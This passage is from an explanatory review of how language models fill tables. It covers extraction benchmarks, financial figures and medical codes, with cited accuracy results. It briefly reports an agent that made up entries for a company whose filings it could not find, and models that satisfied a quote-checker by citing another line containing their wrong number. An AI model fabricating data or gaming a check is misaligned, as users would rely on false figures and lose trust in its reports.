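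Some of the errors are still serious. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35".

Model size affects accuracy much less here than when models answer from memory. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, got 79.8% of the values right on the Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 got 79.5% at its minimum reasoning setting. In closed-book tests, a model of Phi-4's size misses most of the obscure facts that the largest models get right.

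### Errors in the answer keys

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the benchmark. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) report major errors in the answer keys of every public extraction dataset they studied. They corrected some of these datasets for their own benchmark. In one collection of financial texts, they removed five fields with unclear or overlapping definitions, such as "Sector" and "BusinessUnit", and merged two location fields that annotators had used inconsistently.

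Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which sells software for finding such errors, so they stand to gain if the problem looks serious. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their Wikipedia records still contained errors after checking. That is far too few to explain why the best model gets 17% of values wrong, but enough to change the ranking of the top models, whose scores differ by less than one point.

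### When a table contradicts the model's memory

Even with the right data in the prompt, a model may answer from memory. Wang and Liu (2026) tested this in *The Table Says Otherwise*, using a football database. They made a second version of the database and changed facts that models are likely to know, such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' dates of birth. They then asked models 214 matched questions about each version, without telling the models which version it was. The correct answer was always the one in the supplied tables.

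| Model | Look up one row: real, altered | Follow links between tables: real, altered | Several steps, such as sorting by date: real, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98%, 100% | 95%, 89% | 95%, 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100%, 100% | 95%, 85% | 77%, 58% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98%, 97% | 90%, 70% | 66%, 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89%, 69% | 78%, 35% | 41%, 31% |

The stronger models copied a single altered value almost perfectly. They did worse when they had to combine tables, and the altered facts then made a clear difference. The last column covers only 74 questions, so Gemini's gap of four questions there could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini's gap is 14 questions.

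The gap has two possible reasons. A model may read the altered value and then replace it with the one it remembers, or it may fail to find the right row and guess from memory, which gives the correct answer for the real database and the wrong one for the altered version. Wang and Liu found that many of the models' explanations cited real-world facts, which is consistent with both. They plan to check how often the wrong answers match the original database and how well the models do without any tables.

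Tests that use well-known facts overstate how well models read tables, because a model can answer correctly from memory even when it misreads the table. The risk is greatest when the supplied data differ from widely published data, for example because a company has revised its figures or is modelling a hypothetical case.

### Does the format itself cause errors?

Some research suggests that asking for a fixed format makes models less accurate. Singh and colleagues cite *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024), which found that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. They also cite Park and colleagues (2024), who showed that simple forms of constrained decoding can make a model produce valid output with worse content. One likely reason is that a strict schema can leave no room for intermediate steps, so the model has to write the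 answer before working it out.

In their own small test of constrained decoding on the meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues found almost no such effect for extraction. A record that breaks the schema scores zero, so dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid records roughly estimates accuracy on the valid records alone.

| Model | Valid records: without, with | Values correct: without, with | Estimate for valid records only: without, with |
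|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86%, 96% | 23.7%, 27.0% | 28%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, 87% | 19.0%, 21.2% | 25%, 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87%, 81% | 18.0%, 17.3% | 21%, 21% |

Constrained decoding changed how many records were valid but hardly changed the values inside them. This is consistent with the research on reasoning, since copying a value takes few intermediate steps. Constrained decoding is more likely to cause errors in cells that require a calculation or a judgement. For those cells, letting the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the record is probably safer.

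### Splitting the work

Splitting a table between several agents resembles row-by-row prompting from memory. In WideSearch, a main agent divides the task among other agents that search in parallel, then combines their results. Across seven models, this raised average cell recall from 47% to 53% and precision from 63% to 66%. But the multi-agent systems also made roughly two to four times as many searches, so some of the gain may come from searching more.

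More searching seems to help a given model. In OpenRouter's tests, raising the limit from one search turn to 25 increased GPT-5.6 Sol's cell score by about four points and its share of complete tables from 13% to 21%. *Ko-WideSearch* reports that more searching does not produce more complete tables, but it compares different models, and weak models may search a lot because they are failing.

*SearchOS-V1* adds a shared record of which cells are still empty and which searches have already failed. Whenever an agent finishes, the system gives it another gap to fill. Cell recall was 79.7%, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and precision was 83.9%, compared with 82.9%. The shared record thus mainly helps agents find missing values and does little to correct values they have misread.

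### A source for every cell

*SearchOS-V1* also requires a source for each value:

1. When an agent opens a page, a separate model extracts possible values, each with the row and column it belongs to, the web address and the supporting passage.
2. The software accepts a value only if it fits a cell in the table and the passage really appears on the page.
3. If two sources disagree, the software keeps both and marks the cell as conflicting.
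4. Cells without an accepted value stay on the list of gaps.

This should prevent invented values such as the $15 park fee, because no page would contain a supporting passage. It might not catch the grade that Gemini assigned to Harvard, since that figure appeared on a real page for another university. The paper doesn't test the rule separately from the rest of the system. The one-point difference in precision suggests the rule doesn't eliminate many wrong values, though it should let a person check values much faster.

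### Confidence scores for each field

Another remedy is to have a second model estimate which fields are likely to be wrong, so that people can check those first. The method that Goh and Mueller propose, called CONSTRUCT, makes five calls to a checking model in parallel. Each call includes the original prompt, the schema and the finished record, and the calls are of three kinds:

- Some ask how likely it is that the whole record is correct.
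- Some ask for a score between 0 and 1 for every field.
- Some ask for a list of doubtful fields and then a score for the whole record. A listed field gets 0.1 and every other field 0.9.

A field's final score is the average of its scores from the different calls. To score the whole record, the method combines the field scores from each call of the second kind using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. It then averages the results with the other whole-record scores.

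In one example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 is for $1,530.00, but the record gives the date as 31 February and the amount as 1530.50. The fields score 0.99 for the vendor, 0.03 for the date, 0.16 for the amount and 0.98 for the currency. Their ordinary average is 0.54, which makes the record look merely uncertain. Their harmonic mean is 0.10, which is correctly a sign that something is wrong.

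Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT finds errors with significantly higher precision and recall than existing methods, including in records generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They also suggest that people might need to review only 1% to 5% of cases. That is realistic only if nearly all records are correct. With 20 fields per record and 99% accuracy per field, 18% of records would contain at least one error. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, around half the records contain an error, although some of those errors are only differences in wording. The method also needs a document to check against. If the first model wrote the table from memory, the checker can use only its own memory, which may have the same gaps.

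### Querying a database

If the data are already in a database, a model can write an SQL query, and ordinary software can run it and put the results straight into the table. The model never copies the digits itself, so it can't swap two of them or replace a value with one it remembers. The number of rows doesn't matter either, because the database returns every row that meets the query's conditions.

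The model can still write the wrong query, such as one with the wrong column or date range, and this could affect the whole table. But a person can read one query much faster than a thousand cells. Wang and Liu point out that altered facts wouldn't affect how SQL runs, and they plan to compare querying with direct answers for accuracy, speed and cost. Until they do, the case for querying rests mainly on how databases work, and it's unclear how often mistaken queries would cancel out the benefit.

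## Company figures and other financial data

Financial tables are often large, nearly every cell holds a number, and few people write about most of the companies in them. Without documents, models recall the recent revenue of large companies fairly well, but do badly on small companies and earlier decades. When given company filings, they often find the right line but give a figure in the wrong unit or from the wrong period.

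### Revenue from memory

In the largest closed-book test, Shah, Ye and colleagues (*Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, 2025) asked models for a named company's revenue in a given financial year. Their 197,011 questions covered 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. They put every question to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models. They also put a sample of 8,600 questions to three more expensive models and got similar results.

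An answer counted as correct if it was less than 10% away from the true revenue, as a hallucination if it was further away, and as a non-answer if it contained no number.

Llama 3 70B gave the correct revenue for 6.32% of companies in 1995 and 54.17% in 2017. All four main models were more accurate for recent years than for early ones, but their accuracy dipped in 2021 and 2022. US companies' annual filings have been free to read online since 1995, so publication alone doesn't ensure that a model learns a figure. The researchers don't explain the dip. Perhaps few texts had repeated the newest figures when developers collected the models' training data.

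Different companies were listed in different years, which could have distorted the trend. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 430 companies that were listed in all 43 years, and the trend remained.

The 10% tolerance makes the test easier, because a model that gives the previous year's revenue still passes if the company grows by 5% a year. GPT-4o's results followed the same pattern with tolerances of 5% and 20%, so the tolerance doesn't explain the differences between companies or years. However, it does mean that fewer than 54% of Llama 3 70B's figures for 2017 might be accurate enough for a financial table.

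### Company size, investor attention and readability

Shah and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how a company's characteristics relate to the odds of a correct answer, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of being correct. For Llama 3 70B, the odds were about 2.7 times as high when a company's market value (share price times number of shares) was ten times as large (coefficient 1.0091, e^1.0091 ≈ 2.7).

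If the model has a 20% chance of being right about one company, its odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. For a company worth ten times as much, the odds are 0.25 × 2.74 = 0.69, a probability of about 41% (0.69 ÷ 1.69). Another tenfold increase in value would raise the probability to about 65%.

The same conversion gives these multipliers for the other characteristics:

| Difference between companies | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
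|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the market value | 2.74 | 3.63 | 2.51 |
| More small investors holding the share | 1.11 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| More visits to its regulatory filings | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| More attention from professional investors | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Filings that are harder to read | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

(Every row except the top one is for a difference of one standard deviation, so its size can't be compared directly with the top row.)

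The measure of professional attention compares current news reading and searches about a company with their level over the previous 30 days. A company that investors always follow closely therefore scores no higher than an obscure one with low but steady interest, which may be why this measure makes almost no difference.

Each regression includes the year but only one company characteristic. Small investors tend to hold shares in large companies, so size could explain some or all of the apparent effect of their attention. Readability has the same problem, and its effect is small. The evidence for an effect of size is much stronger, though size is probably only a proxy for how many texts repeat a company's revenue.

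### Why wrong answers also become more common

The models also gave more wrong numbers for larger companies. A tenfold larger market value multiplied Llama 3 70B's odds of a wrong number by about 1.2. Correct and wrong answers could both increase because the model declined to answer less often.

Suppose the model answers 20% of questions about a smaller company correctly, gives a wrong number for 30% and gives no number for the other 50%. Applying the two multipliers to these invented starting values gives the following:

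| | Smaller company | Ten times the market value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 41% |
| Wrong | 30% | 34% |
| No number | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong, as a share of all failures | 38% | 58% |
| Wrong, as a share of the numbers given | 60% | 45% |

The model gives more wrong numbers for the larger company, but any number it gives is more likely to be right. The last row is the relevant one for someone who already has a figure from the model.

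In their regressions on company size, Shah and colleagues measure hallucination as the share of all answers that are wrong numbers (second row). Their charts by year instead show the share of failures that are wrong numbers (fourth row). By the charts' measure, a model that always gave a number and was right 99% of the time would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because all its failures would be wrong numbers.

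The finding that models hallucinate more about recent years is weaker than the finding about size. Llama 3 70B was right for 54% of companies in 2017, so it gave wrong numbers for at most 46%. In 1995 it was right for only 6%, so the maximum was 94%. The share of all answers that were wrong could therefore have fallen between those years even though the rate in the chart rose.

The researchers suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent years. This may be because a familiar company name makes a model more likely to answer, even when it hasn't learned the figure for that year.

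### Newer models and share prices

*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023), an early study, tested whether language models could give companies' share prices on four dates in 2022. Llama 2 7B never gave the exact price and was off by more than $6,300 on average, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined every question. After seeing one example, Llama 2 wrote the correct request to a price database every time.

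Later models have memorized much more about well-known shares. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), models averaged 85% on questions about past prices, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day.

Newer models also remember more revenue figures. Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, asked two models for 126 annual revenues of 19 companies, including AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, for fiscal years 2018 to 2024. The prompts told the models to answer "UNKNOWN" instead of estimating. Qwen 3.8 27B came within 5% of the actual figure in 49% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 84%. The tolerance was stricter than the one Shah and colleagues used, but the companies and years were easier. These results don't show that newer models know the revenue of small companies, and nobody appears to have repeated Shah and colleagues' larger study on models from 2026.

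Ye also gives an example of a figure with two correct values. AMD first reported revenue of $5.329 billion for 2017 and later restated it as $5.253 billion. Its 2018 revenue was $6.475 billion, so it grew 21.5% by the original figure and 23.3% by the restated one.

### Units and scale in filings

A filing usually states once, above a table, that its figures are in thousands or millions. A model can copy the digits correctly and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand if it misses that line.

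*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions about 90 recent annual and quarterly filings from 45 large US companies. For each question, the model received three pages and had to give the value, its scale, the page and a word-for-word quote containing the value. A program checked that the quote was on the page and contained the value. The correct answers came from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings.

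The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, correctly answered 82.7% of the questions whose answers were on the pages. Across all ten models, 944 wrong answers to such questions passed every automatic check. They fall into three groups:

| Error | Share of the wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Right digits, wrong unit or scale | 57% |
| Right line, wrong period or column | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

These shares cover only the errors that the program missed, which matter most to a user who relies on such a program. Excluding the 30 questions for which the page didn't state the scale lowers the share of unit and scale errors only to 54%.

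Telling a model which check it had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks, and it significantly increased that number for four models. A model can satisfy the checker by finding another line that contains its wrong number. Reasoning before answering worked better, and cut wrong answers that passed from 110 to 61 per 1,000 questions for GLM-4.6V-Flash.

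*FAITH* (2025) uses annual reports of S&P 500 companies and scores values and units separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.8% of values and 93.1% of units right on the main set, which a language model labelled, and 95.7% of values and 97.7% of units right on a smaller set labelled by people. It did worse on units than on values only on the main set, so some of the apparent unit errors there may be mistakes in the labels.

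Number formats can cause scale errors too. A cash-flow table in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, gives one year's revenue as 1.318.171,71 in thousands of dollars. This is about $1.3 billion, but software that uses commas to separate thousands could misread it.

### Periods and signs

Quarterly filings often put three-month and year-to-date figures side by side, each with the previous year's figure for comparison. The ten models that Nandula tested averaged 79% on current figures in the main financial statements and about 67% on figures for the previous period. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which has four figures, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145.

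Period errors are also the most common kind when an agent looks up figures in a database. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) asked agents for 500 individual company figures. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with a financial database, got 90.8% right. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period, nine the wrong data series and only one the wrong sign.

Many of these errors come from different conventions for naming financial years. The database labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while agents tended to ask for 2023. Claude answered only 11 of 17 questions (65%) correctly for non-US companies whose year ends in March, compared with about 96% for companies whose year ends in December. Explaining the convention in the tool's instructions would probably prevent many of them. The researchers work for the company that owns the database, and the questions came from that database,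 so the 90.8% may be higher than the same agent would achieve with another source.

Neither study is good evidence that sign errors are rare. Nandula ignores the sign when grading, because companies display negative values inconsistently. Kim and Huang let the judge accept brackets or a word such as "loss" in place of a minus sign. These choices are reasonable for grading a sentence, but adding up a spreadsheet column requires the actual sign.

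### Tables of many companies

Calculations from a few figures seem to be fairly easy for a strong model. In *FAITH*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.8% on direct lookups and 96.3% on calculations with two variables. Calculations across many companies are much harder.

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on questions about 24 spreadsheets of companies owned by private equity funds. The companies were invented, but the layouts followed real files. The models received each spreadsheet as plain text and could not run code.

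| Question | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 89% | 94% |
| Find a total, average or maximum | 54% | 76% |
| Count companies in each fund | 42% | 67% |
| Sort companies by earnings | 38% | 79% |
| Find the median debt ratio for all funds | 20% | 33% |

Accuracy averaged 48.6% on the largest spreadsheet, which lists 152 companies in eight funds, and 86.2% on the easiest, which lists about 59 companies in five funds. When the researchers removed about a third of the rows from the largest file, the average rose to 67.2% in one version and 63.1% in another. This result is better evidence that size affects accuracy than a comparison of unrelated files, but the researchers also changed the layout.

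Across the other files, accuracy doesn't simply fall as size increases. Models averaged 56.8% on a spreadsheet with 34 companies and 70.7% on one with 114. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 82% both on the largest file and overall, though one file has only 22 questions. Many answers also have more parts when there are more funds, so some of the drop may come from the same arithmetic that lowers row scores.

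Ravnik and colleagues suggest having the model extract one company at a time and leaving the calculations to ordinary code. This fits their results, but they didn't test it.

Bankers compare similar companies in tables called trading comparables. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) found that these tables were among the harder tasks for agents doing the work of junior investment bankers. The agents could search filings and market data, and had to produce finished spreadsheets and slides. The best model, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half the grading criteria, and bankers rated none of the outputs they assessed as ready to send.

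Some of the errors would be hard to spot in a finished table. One presentation listed a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The lower figure was labeled "last twelve months" and the higher one "2025", so the agent may have mixed two periods. In a table of competing drugs, GPT-5.4 found no filings for one company and made up the missing entries, although it had noted that it should not rely on memory. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a better model can also produce work that is harder to check. In *MBABench-2.0*, an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 correctly solved a hard task with nested formulas in roughly 150,000 cells.

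### A peer-comparison table

Suppose an analyst asks for a comparison of four companies, two large and two small. These are the correct figures, in millions of dollars (the companies are invented):

| Company | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating profit | Previous year's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 48,200 | 41,000 | 7,200 | 45,900 | 5.0% |
| Birch | 21,500 | 19,350 | 2,150 | 20,000 | 7.5% |
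| Cedar | 310 | 285 | 25 | 270 | 14.8% |
| Dogwood | 84 | 91 | −7 | 70 | 20.0% |

If the model works from memory, Dogwood's row is the most likely to be wrong. If Dogwood's market value is a thousandth of Aster's and Llama 3 70B has a 70% chance of getting Aster's revenue right, the coefficient from Shah and colleagues implies a chance of about 10% for Dogwood's. Newer models may do better, but costs and profits are probably harder to get right than revenue because fewer texts repeat them.

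If the model has the filings, the company's size matters less. The main risks then come from how the companies report their figures. Dogwood reports in thousands and Aster in millions, their financial years end in different months, and one of them has restated its previous year's revenue.

An accounting identity, revenue minus operating costs equals operating profit, catches some errors and misses others.

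| Error | Does the identity catch it? |
|---|---|
| Two digits of Aster's revenue are swapped (42,800) | Yes |
| Dogwood's loss appears as a profit of 7 | Yes |
| Only Cedar's revenue is in thousands (310,000) | Yes |
| Cedar's whole row is in thousands | No, though Cedar would look larger than Aster |
| Birch's whole row is a year too old | No |
| Cedar's previous revenue is the figure before a restatement | No |
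| The model invents Dogwood's row and makes it add up | No |

As with other checks between cells, an error also gets through if the model calculated the profit from a wrong revenue figure.

A total is even less useful for catching errors in the small companies' figures. The four revenues add up to 70,094, so if the model gave Dogwood's revenue as 96 instead of 84, the total would change by only 0.02%, which rounding could easily hide. But Dogwood's growth would rise from 20% to 37%, and the average growth of the four companies would rise from 11.8% to 16.1%. Each company counts equally in that average, so an error in the row the model is least likely to know can distort the comparison as much as an error in any other.

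To catch period and unit errors, Nandula proposes that a program also require the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units, then check that both belong to the chosen figure. This should catch Birch's outdated row and Cedar's row in thousands. Nobody has yet tested how reliably it would work.

The amount of checking needed depends on the use. Ravnik and colleagues write that finance professionals often expect automated work to be about 97% accurate, but they describe this as a rule of thumb from experience, not a regulatory standard. If each of the 20 numeric cells in the table above had a 97% chance of being correct, and errors were independent, the table would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error.

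## Medical codes, doses and clinical tables

Hospitals record diagnoses, procedures and test results as short codes, which they use for billing, statistics and research. In the US version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10-CM), for example, M25.562 means pain in the left knee. Codes make a good test of memory because each one is either right or wrong and hard to guess. Language models get many of the common codes right but few of the rare ones, and they sometimes write codes that don't exist. A model that reads from a patient's notes or a table of clinical trials relies less on memory, but it can still misread a value or overlook a row.

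### Diagnosis codes from memory

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official description of every billing code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year and asked for the code. GPT-4, the best model they tested in late 2023, got exactly the right code for 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM diagnosis descriptions. It did better on the older ICD-9-CM (45.9%) and on procedure codes (49.8%). Llama 2 70B got less than 3% right in all three systems.

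Many wrong codes were close to the right one. The first three characters of an ICD code give the general category, and the rest add details such as which side of the body is affected. GPT-4's errors were most likely to come after the third character. *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* found the same pattern when GPT-4 converted Canadian ICD-10 codes into ICD-9-CM. The model got 84.3% right to three digits but only 48.6% to five.

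*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on SNOMED CT, a more detailed vocabulary for labelling individual phrases in a patient's notes. The models received hospital discharge summaries with phrases marked and had to write each phrase's code from memory. The next table splits their answers into three groups, with GPT-4's results from the earlier study for comparison.

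| Model and vocabulary | Right code | Real code, but wrong | Code does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ICD-10-CM | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2, SNOMED CT | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SNOMED CT | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SNOMED CT | 45% | 41% | 14% |

The table doesn't show whether models have improved since GPT-4, because a phrase in a doctor's note is harder to code than an official description. Born and colleagues also work for a company that sells a rival system, and they used that system to revise the answer key. This may make the models' accuracy look lower than it is, since the key follows the system's own choices about how specific a code should be. The share of invented codes is more reliable, because a code either exists or doesn't. (The paper's introduction gives a higher range, 20% to 55%, because it counts each distinct code once, however often a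 model wrote it.)

Software can catch most invented SNOMED codes because the last digit of every code is a check digit, calculated from the others. In most of the tests, this digit was wrong in more than 99% of the invented codes. A random number would pass the check about one time in ten, so the invented codes are probably not random. Many may be real codes with one wrong digit, which is the kind of mistake a check digit is designed to catch. But the check cannot catch real codes that are wrong, and these are at least twice as common as invented codes for every model in the table.

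### Common and rare codes

Soroush and colleagues also sampled 200 ICD-10-CM codes, weighted by how often the hospitals used them. GPT-4 got 75.5% of these right, more than twice its score on the full list. The hospitals had used the median code in the sample 1,735 times in the year, compared with nine times for the median code on the full list. GPT-4's accuracy would be closer to 75.5% on a hospital's usual mix of patients, but about two thirds of the rows would be wrong in a table with one row for every diagnosis.

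Frequency may not explain the whole gap. The models also did better on shorter codes and shorter descriptions, and common diagnoses may have both. For ICD-10-CM, accuracy correlated more strongly with code length than with code frequency.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found a steeper gradient. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the identifiers of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms in which ataxia is HP:0001251. The models got about 9% right overall. Accuracy was only 0.3% on the 40% of terms never used to describe a disease in the ontology's own database, so it must have been about 15% on the rest.

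Most medical codes are rare identifiers for common terms. In PubMed Central, a large archive of medical papers, a search for a term returned 30,903 results on average, while a search for its identifier returned 1.1. A model can therefore describe a symptom in detail and still have almost no chance of producing its code. *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs* (Do, 2024) had already found that GPT-4 was more accurate on identifiers that appear more often in the literature. GPT-4 was also good at standard gene symbols, which researchers use in ordinary sentences.

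Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, compared whole vocabularies. These are the best scores of Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest of the eight open models they tested:

| Vocabulary | Number of codes | Right code from description |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (diseases) | 12,542 | 31.9% |
| ATC (drugs) | 6,799 | 28.0% |
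| ICF (disability and functioning) | 1,374 | 6.3% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,271 | 5.8% |
| ICD-11 (newer version of ICD-10) | 30,966 | 0.3% |

A likely reason for these differences is that far fewer texts print ICF and ICD-11 codes. The number of codes can't be the main reason, because the ICF has the fewest codes and accuracy on it was among the lowest. Medical training didn't make up for the shortage of text. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, got at most 7.2% of ICD-10 codes right, while Mistral Small, a general model of similar size, got 19.5%.

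Lunardi and colleagues then reversed the question, giving the code and asking for its description. Llama 3.1 70B gave the exact official wording for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but it had failed to give 1,189 of these codes when shown their descriptions. As with GPT-4.1's facts about spouses, accuracy may therefore depend on whether the code or the description is in the key column.

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a concept appears in hospital notes and how often the models invented a code for it. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they counted only invented codes, and a model can also get a rare concept wrong by writing a real code for something else. Frequency in hospital notes is also a poor guide to how often the code appeared in a model's training data. The models invented codes most often for abbreviations such as MCV (the average size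 of a red blood cell), which appear in many blood test results but probably seldom next to a SNOMED code.

The best evidence that exposure matters comes from training models on the codes themselves. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini and a Llama model on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions. Exact matches rose from under 1% to 97%, so models can store the codes, but ordinary training text doesn't repeat most of them often enough. Coding real clinical notes remained harder even after further training, with 69.2% of codes exactly right and 87.2% in the right category.

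### Choosing from a list of real codes

Invented codes almost disappear when software finds likely codes and the model only has to choose one. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on choosing primary care codes from a search engine's results. Most models invented hardly any codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8. However, the models tended not to leave a field empty, and sometimes chose a code even for text that made no sense.

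A model can choose the right code from a list only if the list contains it. In one test by Born and colleagues, models picked out phrases from the notes and then chose from the five SNOMED names most similar to each phrase. Claude Opus 4.6 invented only one code, but its precision was 20%, compared with 68% when it picked out phrases and wrote the codes from memory. The search compared the names with the phrase alone, so it may have missed the right name for an abbreviation such as MCV.

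Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a method that may avoid this problem. The model first writes the diagnosis in plain words. Software then finds ten similar descriptions in more than a million hospital records and shows the model how often doctors used each one. On 500 emergency visits, models using this method did as well as or better than people. According to AJMC (2025), a health care news site, Mount Sinai was piloting the method in its record system.

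A short list of codes is more useful than a complete catalogue. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 code 100 reports of brain tumour operations at a German hospital (*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*). They counted a report as correct only if all its required procedure codes were right.

| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports fully correct | Invented or misused codes |
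|---|---|---|
| Report only | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 51 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| Rules for when to use each code | 79 | 8 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

(The paper also gives 66 incorrect reports for each of the top two rows, which can't be right if 44 of 100 were correct.)

The catalogue halved the number of invented and misused codes but did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. It lists the codes that exist but, unlike the rules, does not explain when to use them for this kind of operation. In the group's previous study, surgeons coded 69% of reports correctly. The rules cover only one kind of operation, so a hospital would need to write many more sets of rules to code all its work this way.

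Some developers no longer use codes written by models. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which provides a set of artificial patient records, discards any SNOMED code a model proposes and uses ordinary software to match the diagnosis to the official list by name.

### Invented diseases and drugs

A user may also misspell a drug or ask about a disease that doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested this with more than 60,000 invented names, including about 1,000 in a medical subset. They made the names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Convulorrhea", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. These are the shares of questions in the medical subset that small models answered instead of declining:

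| General model | Answered | Medical model from the same family | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |

Medical training helped one model and hurt the other, so a medical label is no guarantee that a model will recognise a false name.

The wording of the question mattered more for some larger models. On medical, scientific and legal terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to reject 6% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 42% when asked what they meant. A table request with a misspelled drug in the key column is more like the question about meaning, because it assumes the drug exists. Asking a model to confirm the drug names before asking for doses may help.

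Jung and Gonen argue that invented names are a good stand-in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, models that declined to answer more often on invented terms also tended to do so on rare terms (correlation 0.78). The correlation with common terms was 0.31. These results show that models respond similarly to rare and invented names, but they don't measure how often answers about rare diseases are right.

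### Reading patient notes

When a model turns a doctor's note into a structured record, the diagnosis code is often the field with the most errors. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), models invented codes, wrote only part of a code or added comments that made the JSON invalid. Misreading the note explains only some of these errors, because a note may name the disease without giving its code.

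Accuracy varies greatly with specialty. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, small open models got more than 85% of ICD-10 codes right on German urology notes without extra training, perhaps because the notes needed relatively few different codes. HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), a trade website's summary of a study of 90 hand surgery charts, reports 91.5% accuracy on procedure codes but only 23.9% on diagnosis codes. The most common error in the diagnosis codes was a missing or wrong side of the body.

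Models also make errors by confusing similar names. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that mistook a haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and wrongly added a diabetes code. As with company accounts, a correct number can lead to a false conclusion if the model attaches it to the wrong item.

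Rare codes also remain difficult when the model has the patient's notes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tested PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on hospital notes and their codes. They calculated F1 both over all code assignments, so that common codes dominate, and as an average over codes, so that each code counts equally.

| Codes to choose from | F1 over all assignments | F1 averaged over codes |
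|---|---|---|
| 50 most common | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| Full set | 59.7% | 28.3% |

The two scores are close for common codes and far apart for the full set, so the classifier does much worse on rare codes. PLM-ICD picks from a fixed list and can't invent codes, so the likely problem is that it saw few examples of each rare code in training. Language models may have the same problem. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) gave a language model a list of candidate codes, and rare diagnoses were the main remaining source of errors.

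### Questions about a table of clinical trials

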